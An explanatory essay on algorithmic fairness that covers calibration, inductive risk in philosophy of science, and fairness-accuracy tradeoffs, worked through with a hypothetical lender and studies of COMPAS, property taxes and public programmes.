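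Training for accuracy also serves large groups better than small ones, because each person counts equally towards the average loss. With an excess loss of 0.0001, a second formula from Liu and colleagues limits the calibration gap to about 3 points for a group that makes up half the population, but allows a gap of up to 20 points for a group that makes up 1%. A developer could give members of small groups more weight in training, so counting everyone equally, though appealing, is a choice about how much each group's errors matter.

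Accuracy can mean several things. One measure is the absolute difference between score and outcome. Among applicants with a 35% risk of default, a score of 0.35 is wrong by 0.455 on average, while a score of 0 is wrong by only 0.35. A model trained on this measure would therefore score these applicants as if they had no risk of default. Squared loss and logistic loss, another common choice, both avoid this problem, and the theorem covers both. But logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If someone who will default has a score of 0.01, lowering it to 0.001 raises the squared loss by less than 2% and the logistic loss by 50%.

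Neutralists have a good answer to this last point. Anyone who wants to know probabilities has a reason to use a loss function that rewards correct ones. Squared and logistic loss both do, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, they lead to the same scores. Preferring probabilities does reflect a value, but philosophers call it an epistemic value because it concerns knowledge, and it does not favour any group or policy.

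The threshold is the only choice that everyone agrees involves moral values, but developers often set it too, as Northpointe did when it labelled its scores low, medium and high.

### The argument from inductive risk

A label such as "low risk" resembles what philosophers of science call accepting a hypothesis, and they have argued for decades about whether scientists can do that without making moral judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot:

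1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

We should demand much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

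Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the conclusion follows but rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and has to say whether the batch is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. No single verdict suits both, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the monkey. The scientist should instead report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet decide.

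Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

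In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In a 1978 study of dioxin, researchers examined slides of rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer risks burdensome and unnecessary regulation, while not counting them risks leaving people exposed to a dangerous chemical. Maine weakened its water standards on the basis of an industry-sponsored re-examination. Jeffrey's scientist would begin with the tumour counts, but in this case the counts already depended on which mistakes a researcher was more anxious to avoid.

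Scientists could try to carry their uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies that they often cannot measure it. Studies of rare cancers, for example, rely on death certificates, whose error rates for those diseases are not well known. Any estimate of uncertainty may also be wrong, so scientists would have to decide whether it is good enough, which is another value judgement. Douglas adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics had not addressed this regress. Jeffrey had in fact addressed it, though only briefly.

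Judgements about how well models work carry the same kind of risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which even the best models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss the chance to target help better. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that fail the people they are meant to help.

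### Whether risk scores vindicate Jeffrey

A risk score is almost exactly what Jeffrey wanted scientists to provide. It gives a probability for each person, and someone else makes the decision. A court could use the same score to decide whom to detain and whom to offer support, with a different threshold for each decision, just as the doctor and the vet use different thresholds for the vaccine.

Prediction from large datasets also gives Jeffrey a better answer to the regress than he had in 1956. The hypothetical lender can check its score of 0.35 by counting how many of the 640 applicants with that score default. With that many people, chance would rarely move the observed default rate more than about four percentage points from the true rate. Somebody still has to decide whether that is precise enough, but more records would shrink the margin, and the lender can publish the margin with the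 score.

This works only if people use the probabilities. Many tools convert them into labels or ranks, and a judge who sees "high risk" is relying on a threshold someone else chose. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The defence partly concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. Developers could partly address this concern by giving courts plain probabilities.

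A greater difficulty for Jeffrey is that someone must choose what to assign a probability to. In his example, the scientist starts with a hypothesis that matters to both the doctor and the vet, and only has to estimate how likely it is. In the health case, the score predicted cost, but hospitals used it to find sick patients. The harm occurred even though the score was well calibrated and the decision was left to others.

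Some philosophers had argued that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study. Rudner dismissed this argument as too weak, because opponents could reply that the choice comes before science begins, but it fits this case much better than his own argument does. Neutralists can similarly reply that once someone has chosen the target variable, the probability is a matter of fact. That reply is correct, but it makes neutralism much less useful as a defence of any particular tool, because the company that sells the score has usually chosen the target variable as well.

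### What follows if data do not decide

People who reject neutralism often run three claims together:

1. The data do not determine which measure or target is right.
2. Choosing one expresses values.
3. No choice is better justified than any other.

There is strong evidence that data alone cannot decide which measure is right. A lender's records are the same whether an auditor prefers calibration or equalized odds, and the impossibility theorems show that the auditor cannot avoid the choice by satisfying both. Even predicting defaults takes more than data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that many standard learning algorithms also need a model as input, meaning a set of assumptions about what patterns to expect. Any justification for these algorithms is relative to that model.

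But data may fail to settle a question simply because there is too little of it. The arrest records could not show how many people had committed crimes, although that number was a fact that better evidence might reveal. Choosing between calibration and equalized odds is different, because the auditors could know every fact about the applicants and still disagree about what the lender owes them. A description of what people do is not enough to establish what anyone ought to do.

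The second claim does not automatically follow from the first. A developer may choose squared loss because it is the software's default, and the choice may make no practical difference. A more plausible claim is that a choice involves moral values when the alternatives would harm or help different people, as they did in the health case, whether or not the developer thought about it. Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether scientists make such judgements consciously.

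Neither claim supports the third. Douglas observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Data on error rates cannot show that this policy is right, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to examine a healthy person. Yet hardly anyone would say the opposite policy is equally justified. Similarly, a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients had an excellent reason to stop selecting patients by predicted cost. That reason combines a fact about spending with a value the hospital already held.

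Douglas and Rudner both deny that recognising values in science makes every conclusion equally good. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and even to ask "what value decisions ought to be made". Scientists who ignore these judgements end up making them carelessly.

How far such reasoning can go depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, there may be a correct answer about which errors a court should try hardest to avoid when setting bail, even if nobody has found it yet and the answer for lending is different. Disagreement does not prove that there is no answer, just as it would not in physics. But accepting realism does not settle which measure is correct, so realists still have to argue from cases and principles, as Hedden and Hellman do.

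Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Some think moral claims express attitudes, and others think moral standards are the ones people would agree to under suitable conditions. Both can criticise a choice of measure because it rests on a factual mistake, conflicts with the chooser's other commitments or depends on ignoring the people it harms. A relativist can say that one choice fits a society's standards better than another. Even someone who thinks all moral claims are false can point out that predicted cost is a poor way to find sick people. To reach the third claim, an anti-realist would have to argue that none of these criticisms makes one choice better than another, and that doesn't follow from the limits of data.

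Suppose two auditors know all the facts, reason consistently and have considered everyone affected, but one still insists on a single threshold and the other on equal error rates. A realist would normally say that at least one of them is mistaken, while many anti-realists would say that there might be nothing left for either of them to be mistaken about. Few real disputes about algorithms have reached that point. In the health case, people had not yet noticed what the score was predicting.

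## When a fairness requirement lowers accuracy, and when it does not

Changing a model to satisfy a fairness measure may make its predictions less accurate. Researchers in fair machine learning often assume that it will, but some report models that became both fairer and more accurate. These positions are compatible because the argument that accuracy will fall depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

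### The best rule under a constraint

Suppose a lender could compare every possible rule for approving loans and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes. A regulator then permits only rules with equal false positive rates across groups. This only removes options, so it lowers the best achievable accuracy unless one of the most accurate rules already satisfies the requirement.

This argument assumes that the lender judges both rules on the same data, with the same information about applicants and the same measure of accuracy. It also assumes the lender had found the best rule before the regulator stepped in. Even if all this holds, the argument does not establish how much accuracy the lender loses.

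Equalizing false positive rates can make the hypothetical lender much less accurate. To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 6.7%, the lender can approve two thirds of A's 400 flagged applicants, chosen at random because they all have the same score. Only a quarter of them would repay, so errors in A rise from 300 to about 433, and the false negative rate rises from 40% to 80%.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rules for pretrial detention under several constraints. Without a constraint, the best rule is the single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend. Under statistical parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule still detains the riskiest people in each group but generally needs a different threshold for each. If detention rates must be equal among defendants with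 similar numbers of prior convictions, the best thresholds depend on both race and prior convictions.

Risk thresholds remain the best method when false positive rates must be equal across groups. Suppose a court detains ten defendants with a 20% risk and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. Eight of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. The court could release all ten and detain 20 of the riskier defendants instead. Eight of those 20 would not have committed a violent crime either, so the false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent 12 crimes instead of two. This is an improvement as long as detaining one person does less harm than one violent crime, which is an assumption of the model.

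Corbett-Davies and colleagues then estimated the losses from the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending within two years and assumed the court would detain 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees a single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
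| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

However, the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants but only 18% of white defendants, and its false positive rate was 32% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

These estimates are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from one county a decade ago and rely on arrests as a record of crime. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for its own method on COMPAS data. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, while a measure of the gap in error rates fell from 0.242 to 0.130. The two results are hard to compare, because the newer method left more than half of the gap in place and its accuracy figure counts every kind of mistake equally.

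*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the threshold result to many more fairness measures and to requirements that allow a limited gap between groups. The best rules again use group-specific cutoffs, whatever technique a developer uses to build the model. In one example, a training method produced such cutoffs without access to the protected trait, so hiding group membership does not necessarily prevent a double standard.

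For some measures, the best rule can even turn away the people with the best prospects. The hypothetical lender would have to do this if a regulator required it to lower the repayment rate among approved applicants in group B from 87.5% to group A's 67%. Approving everyone in group B would lower the rate only to 75%, so the lender would have to approve all the riskiest applicants and refuse about 357 of the safest, or adopt an even more restrictive policy.

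### Models that can improve on both counts

A model in use is rarely the best one possible, so its owner may be able to make it fairer without losing accuracy. The same COMPAS experiments included two older methods with accuracies of about 60% and error gaps of about 0.20. A court using either could have raised accuracy and narrowed the error gap by switching to the newer method.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe when such improvements are no longer possible. They measure accuracy by the error in each of two groups and unfairness by the difference between those errors. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the difference is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the results that no available algorithm dominates. A utilitarian, who minimises total error, and an egalitarian,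 who minimises the difference, would choose different points on the frontier, but neither would have reason to choose a point off it.

The frontier can take two shapes, depending on the information the algorithm uses. The inputs are group-balanced if the best rule for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. For example, frequent changes of address might be a good sign among high earners, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low earners, who move because of evictions. A rule that predicts well for one group then predicts badly for the other. Moving along the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's, and no policy on it gives both groups higher errors than another available policy would.

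The inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. This could happen if hospitals keep better records for rich patients than for poor ones. The frontier then has an extra stretch where both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks.

The hypothetical lender's inputs are skewed. The same threshold minimises mistakes in both groups, but it misjudges 30% of group A and 15% of group B. If the lender knows each person's group, the frontier runs from this point to one where it misjudges 30% of both groups, with only B's error rising along the way.

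Equalising the error rates lowers accuracy more if the lender does not know which group each applicant belongs to. The lender then has to treat everyone with the same score alike. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to refuse about 28% of the applicants who score 0.10, chosen by lottery. Most of them belong to group B, so the gap closes, but the error rate is now 30.9% in both groups and everyone is worse off. Choosing this would be levelling down. Liang and colleagues do not take a position on whether that is ever right, but they cite an experiment in which 31% of the subjects preferred more equal payments that left everyone with less.

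*Algorithm Design* also considers laws that restrict which inputs an algorithm may use. It models a regulator who cares about fairness but controls only the inputs, and a company that cares only about accuracy and chooses the algorithm. According to the 2026 version, banning group identity or any other informative input is always a mistake when the inputs are not group-skewed. The regulator would do better to let the company see a coarser or noisier version of that input. When the inputs are group-skewed, a ban may be justified. For example, a university that cannot consider race might have a reason to ignore test scores that predict grades better for some groups than for others.

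### Better information

Better information about applicants changes which combinations of accuracy and fairness the lender can achieve. Suppose the lender obtains rent records for the 400 people in group A who score 0.75, and learns that 320 of them have a 90% risk of default and 80 have a 15% risk. It approves the 80, of whom 68 repay and 12 default. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 6.4%, close to group B's 6.7%, and its errors fall from 300 to 244.

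This nearly eliminates the gap that random approvals could close only by adding 133 errors. The general argument still holds, because the most accurate rule based on the new files may again violate the requirement slightly. But the lender cares about the comparison with its previous model. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites research in which additional data improved both accuracy and fairness.

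### Finding the frontier with limited data

Liang and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how features relate to outcomes in each group. A real lender has to estimate this from records of past borrowers. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies what happens when the lender has a limited number of records and must use one linear formula for everyone.

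They find that the resulting errors can fall very unevenly on the two groups. A formula estimated from a small sample may be only slightly worse overall than the one the lender wanted, yet raise one group's error and lower the other's. In effect, the lender gives more weight to one group than it intended. Collecting more data reduces the problem, and they derive rules for how many records to collect from each group. If the groups are similar, the lender should collect more records from a group whose errors matter more to the lender, or whose features or outcomes vary more. If the same features predict default very differently in each group, and the lender cannot learn about its applicants' characteristics from other sources, it should collect similar numbers of records from both.

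*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops ways to estimate the frontier and the uncertainty around it when outcomes are known for everyone. But lenders never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and measuring accuracy only among borrowers can make a model look better than it is.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a lender can sometimes prove that its model is off the frontier despite these gaps in its records. They measure accuracy by the share of people misjudged and fairness by statistical parity, and make no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. If no set of missing outcomes could put the current model on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing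 outcomes were. The lender can also estimate the frontier itself if refused and approved applicants with the same features would have repaid equally often, but this is a strong assumption when loan officers have seen things that are not in the records.

### When the records are biased

The argument that a fairness requirement lowers accuracy also depends on the data being correct. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when records are biased against one group, a fairness requirement can make a model more accurate.

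Suppose a bank has 900 past borrowers from an advantaged group and 900 from a disadvantaged group. In each group, 450 borrowers had strong files, and 300 of those repaid. The other 450 had weak files, and 150 of those repaid. The most accurate rule is to approve only people with strong files. But the bank has lost a random two thirds of its records of disadvantaged borrowers who repaid.

| Disadvantaged group | Repaid | Defaulted |
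|---|---|---|
| Strong files, in reality | 300 | 150 |
| Strong files, in the records | 100 | 150 |
| Weak files, in reality | 150 | 300 |
| Weak files, in the records | 50 | 300 |

In the surviving records, most people in this group defaulted, even among those with strong files. A model trained for accuracy alone will therefore refuse the whole group.

Now suppose the bank must satisfy equal opportunity (for the hypothetical lender, equal false positive rates) and so approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. The bank cannot refuse the whole disadvantaged group unless it also refuses the whole advantaged group, which would add too many mistakes. Approving strong files in both groups satisfies the requirement, because two thirds of the recorded good borrowers in each group had strong files, a share that the random loss of records did not change. Under the requirement, the bank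 therefore returns to the rule that is best in reality.

| Rule | Mistakes in the records | Mistakes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only strong files in the advantaged group | 450 | 750 |
| Approve strong files in both groups | 500 | 600 |

An auditor who tested both rules on the bank's own records would conclude that fairness had added 50 mistakes, when it had prevented 150. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a similar finding by Wick and colleagues. When they tested a model against simulated fair outcomes, fairness and accuracy rose together.

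Which fairness requirement helps depends on how the records became biased. Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equalized odds and reweighting, which gives the disadvantaged group's recorded successes more influence in training.

| Remedy | Good borrowers missing | Good borrowers recorded as defaulters | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
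| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Equalized odds fails when the records list good borrowers as defaulters, because the best rule then appears to approve too many defaulters in the disadvantaged group. This weakness could matter in practice, since in the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), wrong outcomes in the training data damaged fairness much more than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. Checking calibration would not reveal the problem. In simulations by Baumann, a model stayed calibrated to the biased outcomes while becoming less and less calibrated to the true ones.

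Even equal opportunity corrects for biased data only if the disadvantaged group is not too large and the files are informative enough. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions in Blum and Stangl's main theorem are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to other kinds of data and give conditions under which statistical parity corrects for the bias.

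The most important assumption in this research is that the best rule would be fair if the records were correct. Blum and Stangl assume that both groups really have the same base rate and are equally predictable. They think this is realistic for some crimes, which different groups commit at similar rates although police arrest them at very different rates. But the hypothetical lender's groups really do default at different rates, so the same requirement would make its decisions less accurate when measured against true outcomes as well as against the records. As with arrest records, only outside evidence can show which situation the lender is in.

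### An accounting identity

The impossibility theorems leave open how much unfairness must remain. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for the total. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to any score that is globally calibrated, meaning that 35% of all the people who score 0.35 have the outcome, even if the share differs between groups. For the lender's two groups, the equation is:

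miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of defaulters − A's share of good borrowers)

Miscalibration is the difference in default rates between people in groups A and B who have the same score. Error imbalance is the difference in average scores between people in A and B who have the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of these differences over all scores, and error imbalance is a weighted sum over all outcomes. The weights are largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and outcome.

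The lender's decisions can be treated as a score. Of the 600 people it refuses, 75% would default, so each gets a score of 0.75. Of the 1,400 it approves, 300 default, so each gets a score of about 0.214. The derivation splits the gap between the groups twice, using covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

1. The covariance between default and belonging to group A is 0.0625. With two groups of equal size, this is a quarter of the difference in base rates (0.25 × 0.25).
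2. Group A's average score is 0.429 and group B's is 0.321, which gives a covariance of 0.0268 between score and group. The scores therefore capture only part of the difference in default. The remaining 0.0357 is miscalibration. It arises because 33% of approved applicants in A default, compared with 12.5% in B.
3. Some of the 0.0268 exists because A has more defaulters, and defaulters have higher scores. Their average is 0.257 above that of good borrowers, so this part is 0.257 × 0.0625 = 0.0161. The remaining 0.0107 is error imbalance. It arises because the lender refuses 20% of good borrowers in A and 6.7% in B.
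4. The two remainders add up to 0.0464, which is (1 − 0.257) × 0.0625. For a globally calibrated score, 1 − 0.257 equals the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome (0.174/0.234). Dividing 0.0625 by the same variance gives 0.267, the difference between A's share of defaulters (67%) and its share of good borrowers (40%). The variance cancels, leaving 0.174 × 0.267 = 0.0464.

The lender cannot change the 0.267 by choosing another model, so the total depends only on the mean squared error. The total is zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate model always has a smaller total.

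The equation also explains why some remedies work poorly. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that a score calibrated within groups can equalise only one type of error, and that the best way to do so is to withhold information about randomly chosen people. In the lender's original three-score model, defaulters' scores average 0.59 in group A and 0.52 in group B. To equalise these averages, the lender would have to replace a random 80% or so of group A's scores with the group's base rate of 0.50. Good borrowers in A would then average 0.48 instead of 0.41, further from B's 0.16. The table compares this with approving a random two thirds of A's flagged applicants.

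| What the lender uses | Miscalibration | Error imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three scores | 0 | 0.0435 | 0.0435 |
| Scores with information withheld in A | 0 | 0.0482 | 0.0482 |
| Original decisions | 0.0357 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 |
| Decisions after random approvals in A | 0.0700 | −0.0150 | 0.0550 |

Both remedies remove the gap they target but increase the total. In the last row, good borrowers have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the lender now lends to 80% of defaulters in A and 40% in B. This difference favours applicants in A, so it counts as negative and cancels part of the miscalibration. Otherwise, the total would be 0.085.

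Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. As they gave their models more features, accuracy improved and the total fell almost exactly as predicted. They then applied a range of published fairness methods. On the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total also grew. As they increased the penalty on a logistic regression for unequal scores among people with the outcome, that inequality shrank, but miscalibration grew by more.

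The claim that accuracy and fairness are complements needs some qualification. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total is only a minimum for their combined size. A more accurate model lowers that minimum, but any particular gap may still widen. Someone who objects specifically to unequal false positive rates, as ProPublica did, may reasonably accept a larger total to narrow that gap. The total also leaves out statistical parity, and it is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge most of these limits and stress that the equation cannot determine which kind of unfairness is worse.

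The link with accuracy is weaker when the outcome has more than two possible values. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and every share from zero to one is equally common. The lender can tell from its files only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. If one group contains 90% of the borrowers who repay more than half and 10% of the rest, that group repays 70% on average and the other group 30%. People with the same prediction still repay the same average share in both groups, and people who repay the same share have the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness therefore hold, although the predictions are imperfect and the groups differ. For such outcomes, a more accurate model can even have a larger total departure from the two kinds of fairness, though the mean squared error still limits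 how large that total can be.

### Accuracy, profit and welfare

A less accurate model is not necessarily worse for the lender or for society. Accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a missed default. If a default loses six times as much as a repaid loan earns, the hypothetical lender's most accurate rule makes 450 mistakes and loses 700 units. Its most profitable rule, which also refuses everyone who scores 0.35, makes 642 mistakes but earns 228 units. Lenders already give up accuracy when it pays them to, so losing some accuracy is not by itself a strong objection to a fairness requirement.

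The loss to the decision-maker may also differ from the loss to everyone else. Wilms and Heitz use one set of values for what the decision-maker gains and another for how the decision affects the people being judged. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it includes the crimes prevented and the cost of detention but not the long-term effects of a detention policy. Their figures therefore do not show whether Broward County would have been better or worse off overall with equal false positive rates.

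Suppose again that a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default loses one. Approving two thirds of A's flagged applicants at random costs the lender about 133 units. If each borrower who repays gains six units and each who defaults loses half a unit, the newly approved applicants gain 300 units in total, so the less accurate policy produces more total benefit. With these values, however, approving everyone who scores 0.75, in both groups, would produce even more. The fairness requirement helps only because the lender ignored what a loan was worth to borrowers when setting the original threshold, and lowering the threshold for everyone would correct that more directly.

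## What fairness requirements have cost and whom they have helped

In theory, a fairness requirement lowers the best accuracy a model can reach. In practice, the loss depends on how good the original model was and how fairness is defined. Accuracy doesn't measure what happens to people after a decision, so it can't show whether a requirement leaves the people it is meant to protect better off.

### Property taxes

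American counties tax a home in proportion to an assessor's estimate of its value. If the assessor knows little about the homes, the estimates cluster around the average. Suppose two houses sell for $150,000 and $250,000, but the assessor knows only their floor area, which is the same, and values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper house then pays a third too much tax, and the other owner pays a fifth too little. Economists call such a tax regressive.

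*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* examines whether more accurate assessments are also less regressive, using 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of US counties. It measures accuracy by the average percentage error, which is 27% for the two houses. One of its three fairness measures is the average ratio of assessment to price (1.07 for the two houses) divided by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price (1.00). A result above 1.03 counts as regressive. If the assessor learned more and valued the houses at $170,000 and $230,000, the error would fall to 11% and the fairness measure to just under 1.03.

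The researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each property, such as its size and age, and the other used up to 12 more. With the extra features, accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one change was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra data therefore almost never improved accuracy or fairness at the expense of the other.

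They then added public Census data on neighbourhoods, such as income and education, to counties' existing assessments. They left out 17 states that limit how fast assessments can rise. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures and nine on only one. On average, assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, although we can't tell from neighbourhood averages which owners gained.

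Greater accuracy can still make a tax more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for owners of expensive homes. The paper derives a formula for when this can happen. If the average bias stays the same, the gain in fairness is proportional to the rise in the variance of the assessments plus the fall in their mean squared error, with prices on a logarithmic scale. A more accurate model is therefore less fair only if the variance of its assessments falls by more than their mean squared error does.

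This is strong evidence about the effect of better information, but nobody in the study had to satisfy a fairness requirement with a fixed set of data. A perfectly accurate assessment would satisfy the study's fairness measures but could still violate statistical parity. The study also treats sale prices as true values, though it cites research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods undervalued by as much as 23%.

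### Choosing whom to help

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani imposed a fairness requirement in a study of four programmes that could help only some of the people or places that needed it.

| Programme | Risk predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas | Being booked into jail within a year | White and non-white residents |
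| Safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California | A serious violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for 10,000 students in San Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students old for their grade and others |
| Advice for 1,000 American classroom fundraising projects | Failing to reach the funding goal | Schools with more and less poverty |

The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Without adjustment, recall was higher for one group in every programme. In Kansas, it was about 50% higher for white residents, and the gap among Salvadoran students reached 250%. The researchers then used past data to set a separate cutoff for each group, to equalise recall without changing the number of places, and tested the cutoffs on later data.

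The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of selected people who had the outcome changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. To see how this is possible, suppose a programme has 500 places, and 1,000 people in each of two groups need help. The model finds 150 of them in the first group and 100 in the second, so half of its choices are correct. The programme then moves 50 places from people in the first group with a 50% chance of needing help to people in the second group with a 46% chance. It now finds about 125 in the first group and 123 in the second. Recall is almost equal, and the programme has lost two of its 250 correct choices.

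Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity keeps the loss of accuracy small, because many people near the top of a ranking have the outcome and a small change in the cutoff reaches many of them. They expect larger losses if a programme has many more places, or if the model predicts much worse for one group. They did not test this explanation fully, but in Kansas the loss stayed small at every programme size they tried.

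The hypothetical lender shows when a fairness requirement is expensive, because the next people it could approve in group A are much riskier than anyone it already approves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates of the losses from fairness requirements in Broward County also come from a setting where detention was not especially scarce, since the court detained 30% of defendants.

### Searching for a less discriminatory lending model

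A lender can sometimes avoid separate cutoffs by choosing a different model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person, and can select members of a group at different rates. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The hypothetical lender might find another model that also makes 450 mistakes but refuses 360 people in group A instead of 400. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases" where an algorithm has a disparate impact. This claim would be true even if the alternatives removed only a small part of the disparity.

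American lenders have looked for such models for years, partly for legal reasons. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. Many lenders first rate a model by how directly it affects customers, then check its features for obvious stand-ins for race or sex. Some do this by sorting features into green, yellow and red lists. They then test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Methods of searching for alternatives vary widely, and a team's success often depends on competing business incentives and uncertainty about the law. Interviews are good evidence of what lenders do, but they cannot show how many more people got loans as a result.

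The more models a lender compares, the more likely it also is that the one it picks looks fair only by luck. Rodolfa and colleagues had a similar problem in Kansas when they chose the best model for each ethnic group separately. Together, these models reduced the disparity for Hispanic residents, who were about 11% of the population, less than a single model for everyone did. They did as well only when the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%. A lender should therefore test its chosen model on applicants whose data it didn't use in the search.

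Once a model is on the fairness–accuracy frontier, narrowing the gap between groups further lowers accuracy. Wilms and Heitz traced part of a frontier using census records to predict which people earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people predicted to earn that much. They fitted a standard model on 5,000 records, tested cutoffs for each group on another 40,222, and compared the results with those of a published fairness method.

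The published method was less accurate than the best cutoffs at both levels of fairness tested. One level was the starting point, where neither method was set to reduce the gap and the best cutoff was the same for both groups. Some of the accuracy that a developer loses after adopting fairness software may therefore be due to the software rather than the fairness requirement. But even the best cutoffs lost some accuracy when they were chosen to narrow the gap.

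The best-qualified people can also lose out, because the best rule that meets a fairness requirement sometimes rejects them. This happens in a hypothetical example from Wilms and Heitz, in which success benefits the person selected, failure does equal harm, and both groups must benefit about equally on average.

### What happens after the loan

These figures don't measure how borrowers fare later. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using credit scores that rise when borrowers repay a loan and fall when they default. They assume that a default is worse for the bank than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from a repaid loan. Under that assumption, a bank that seeks only to maximize profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may refuse loans that would have raised it.

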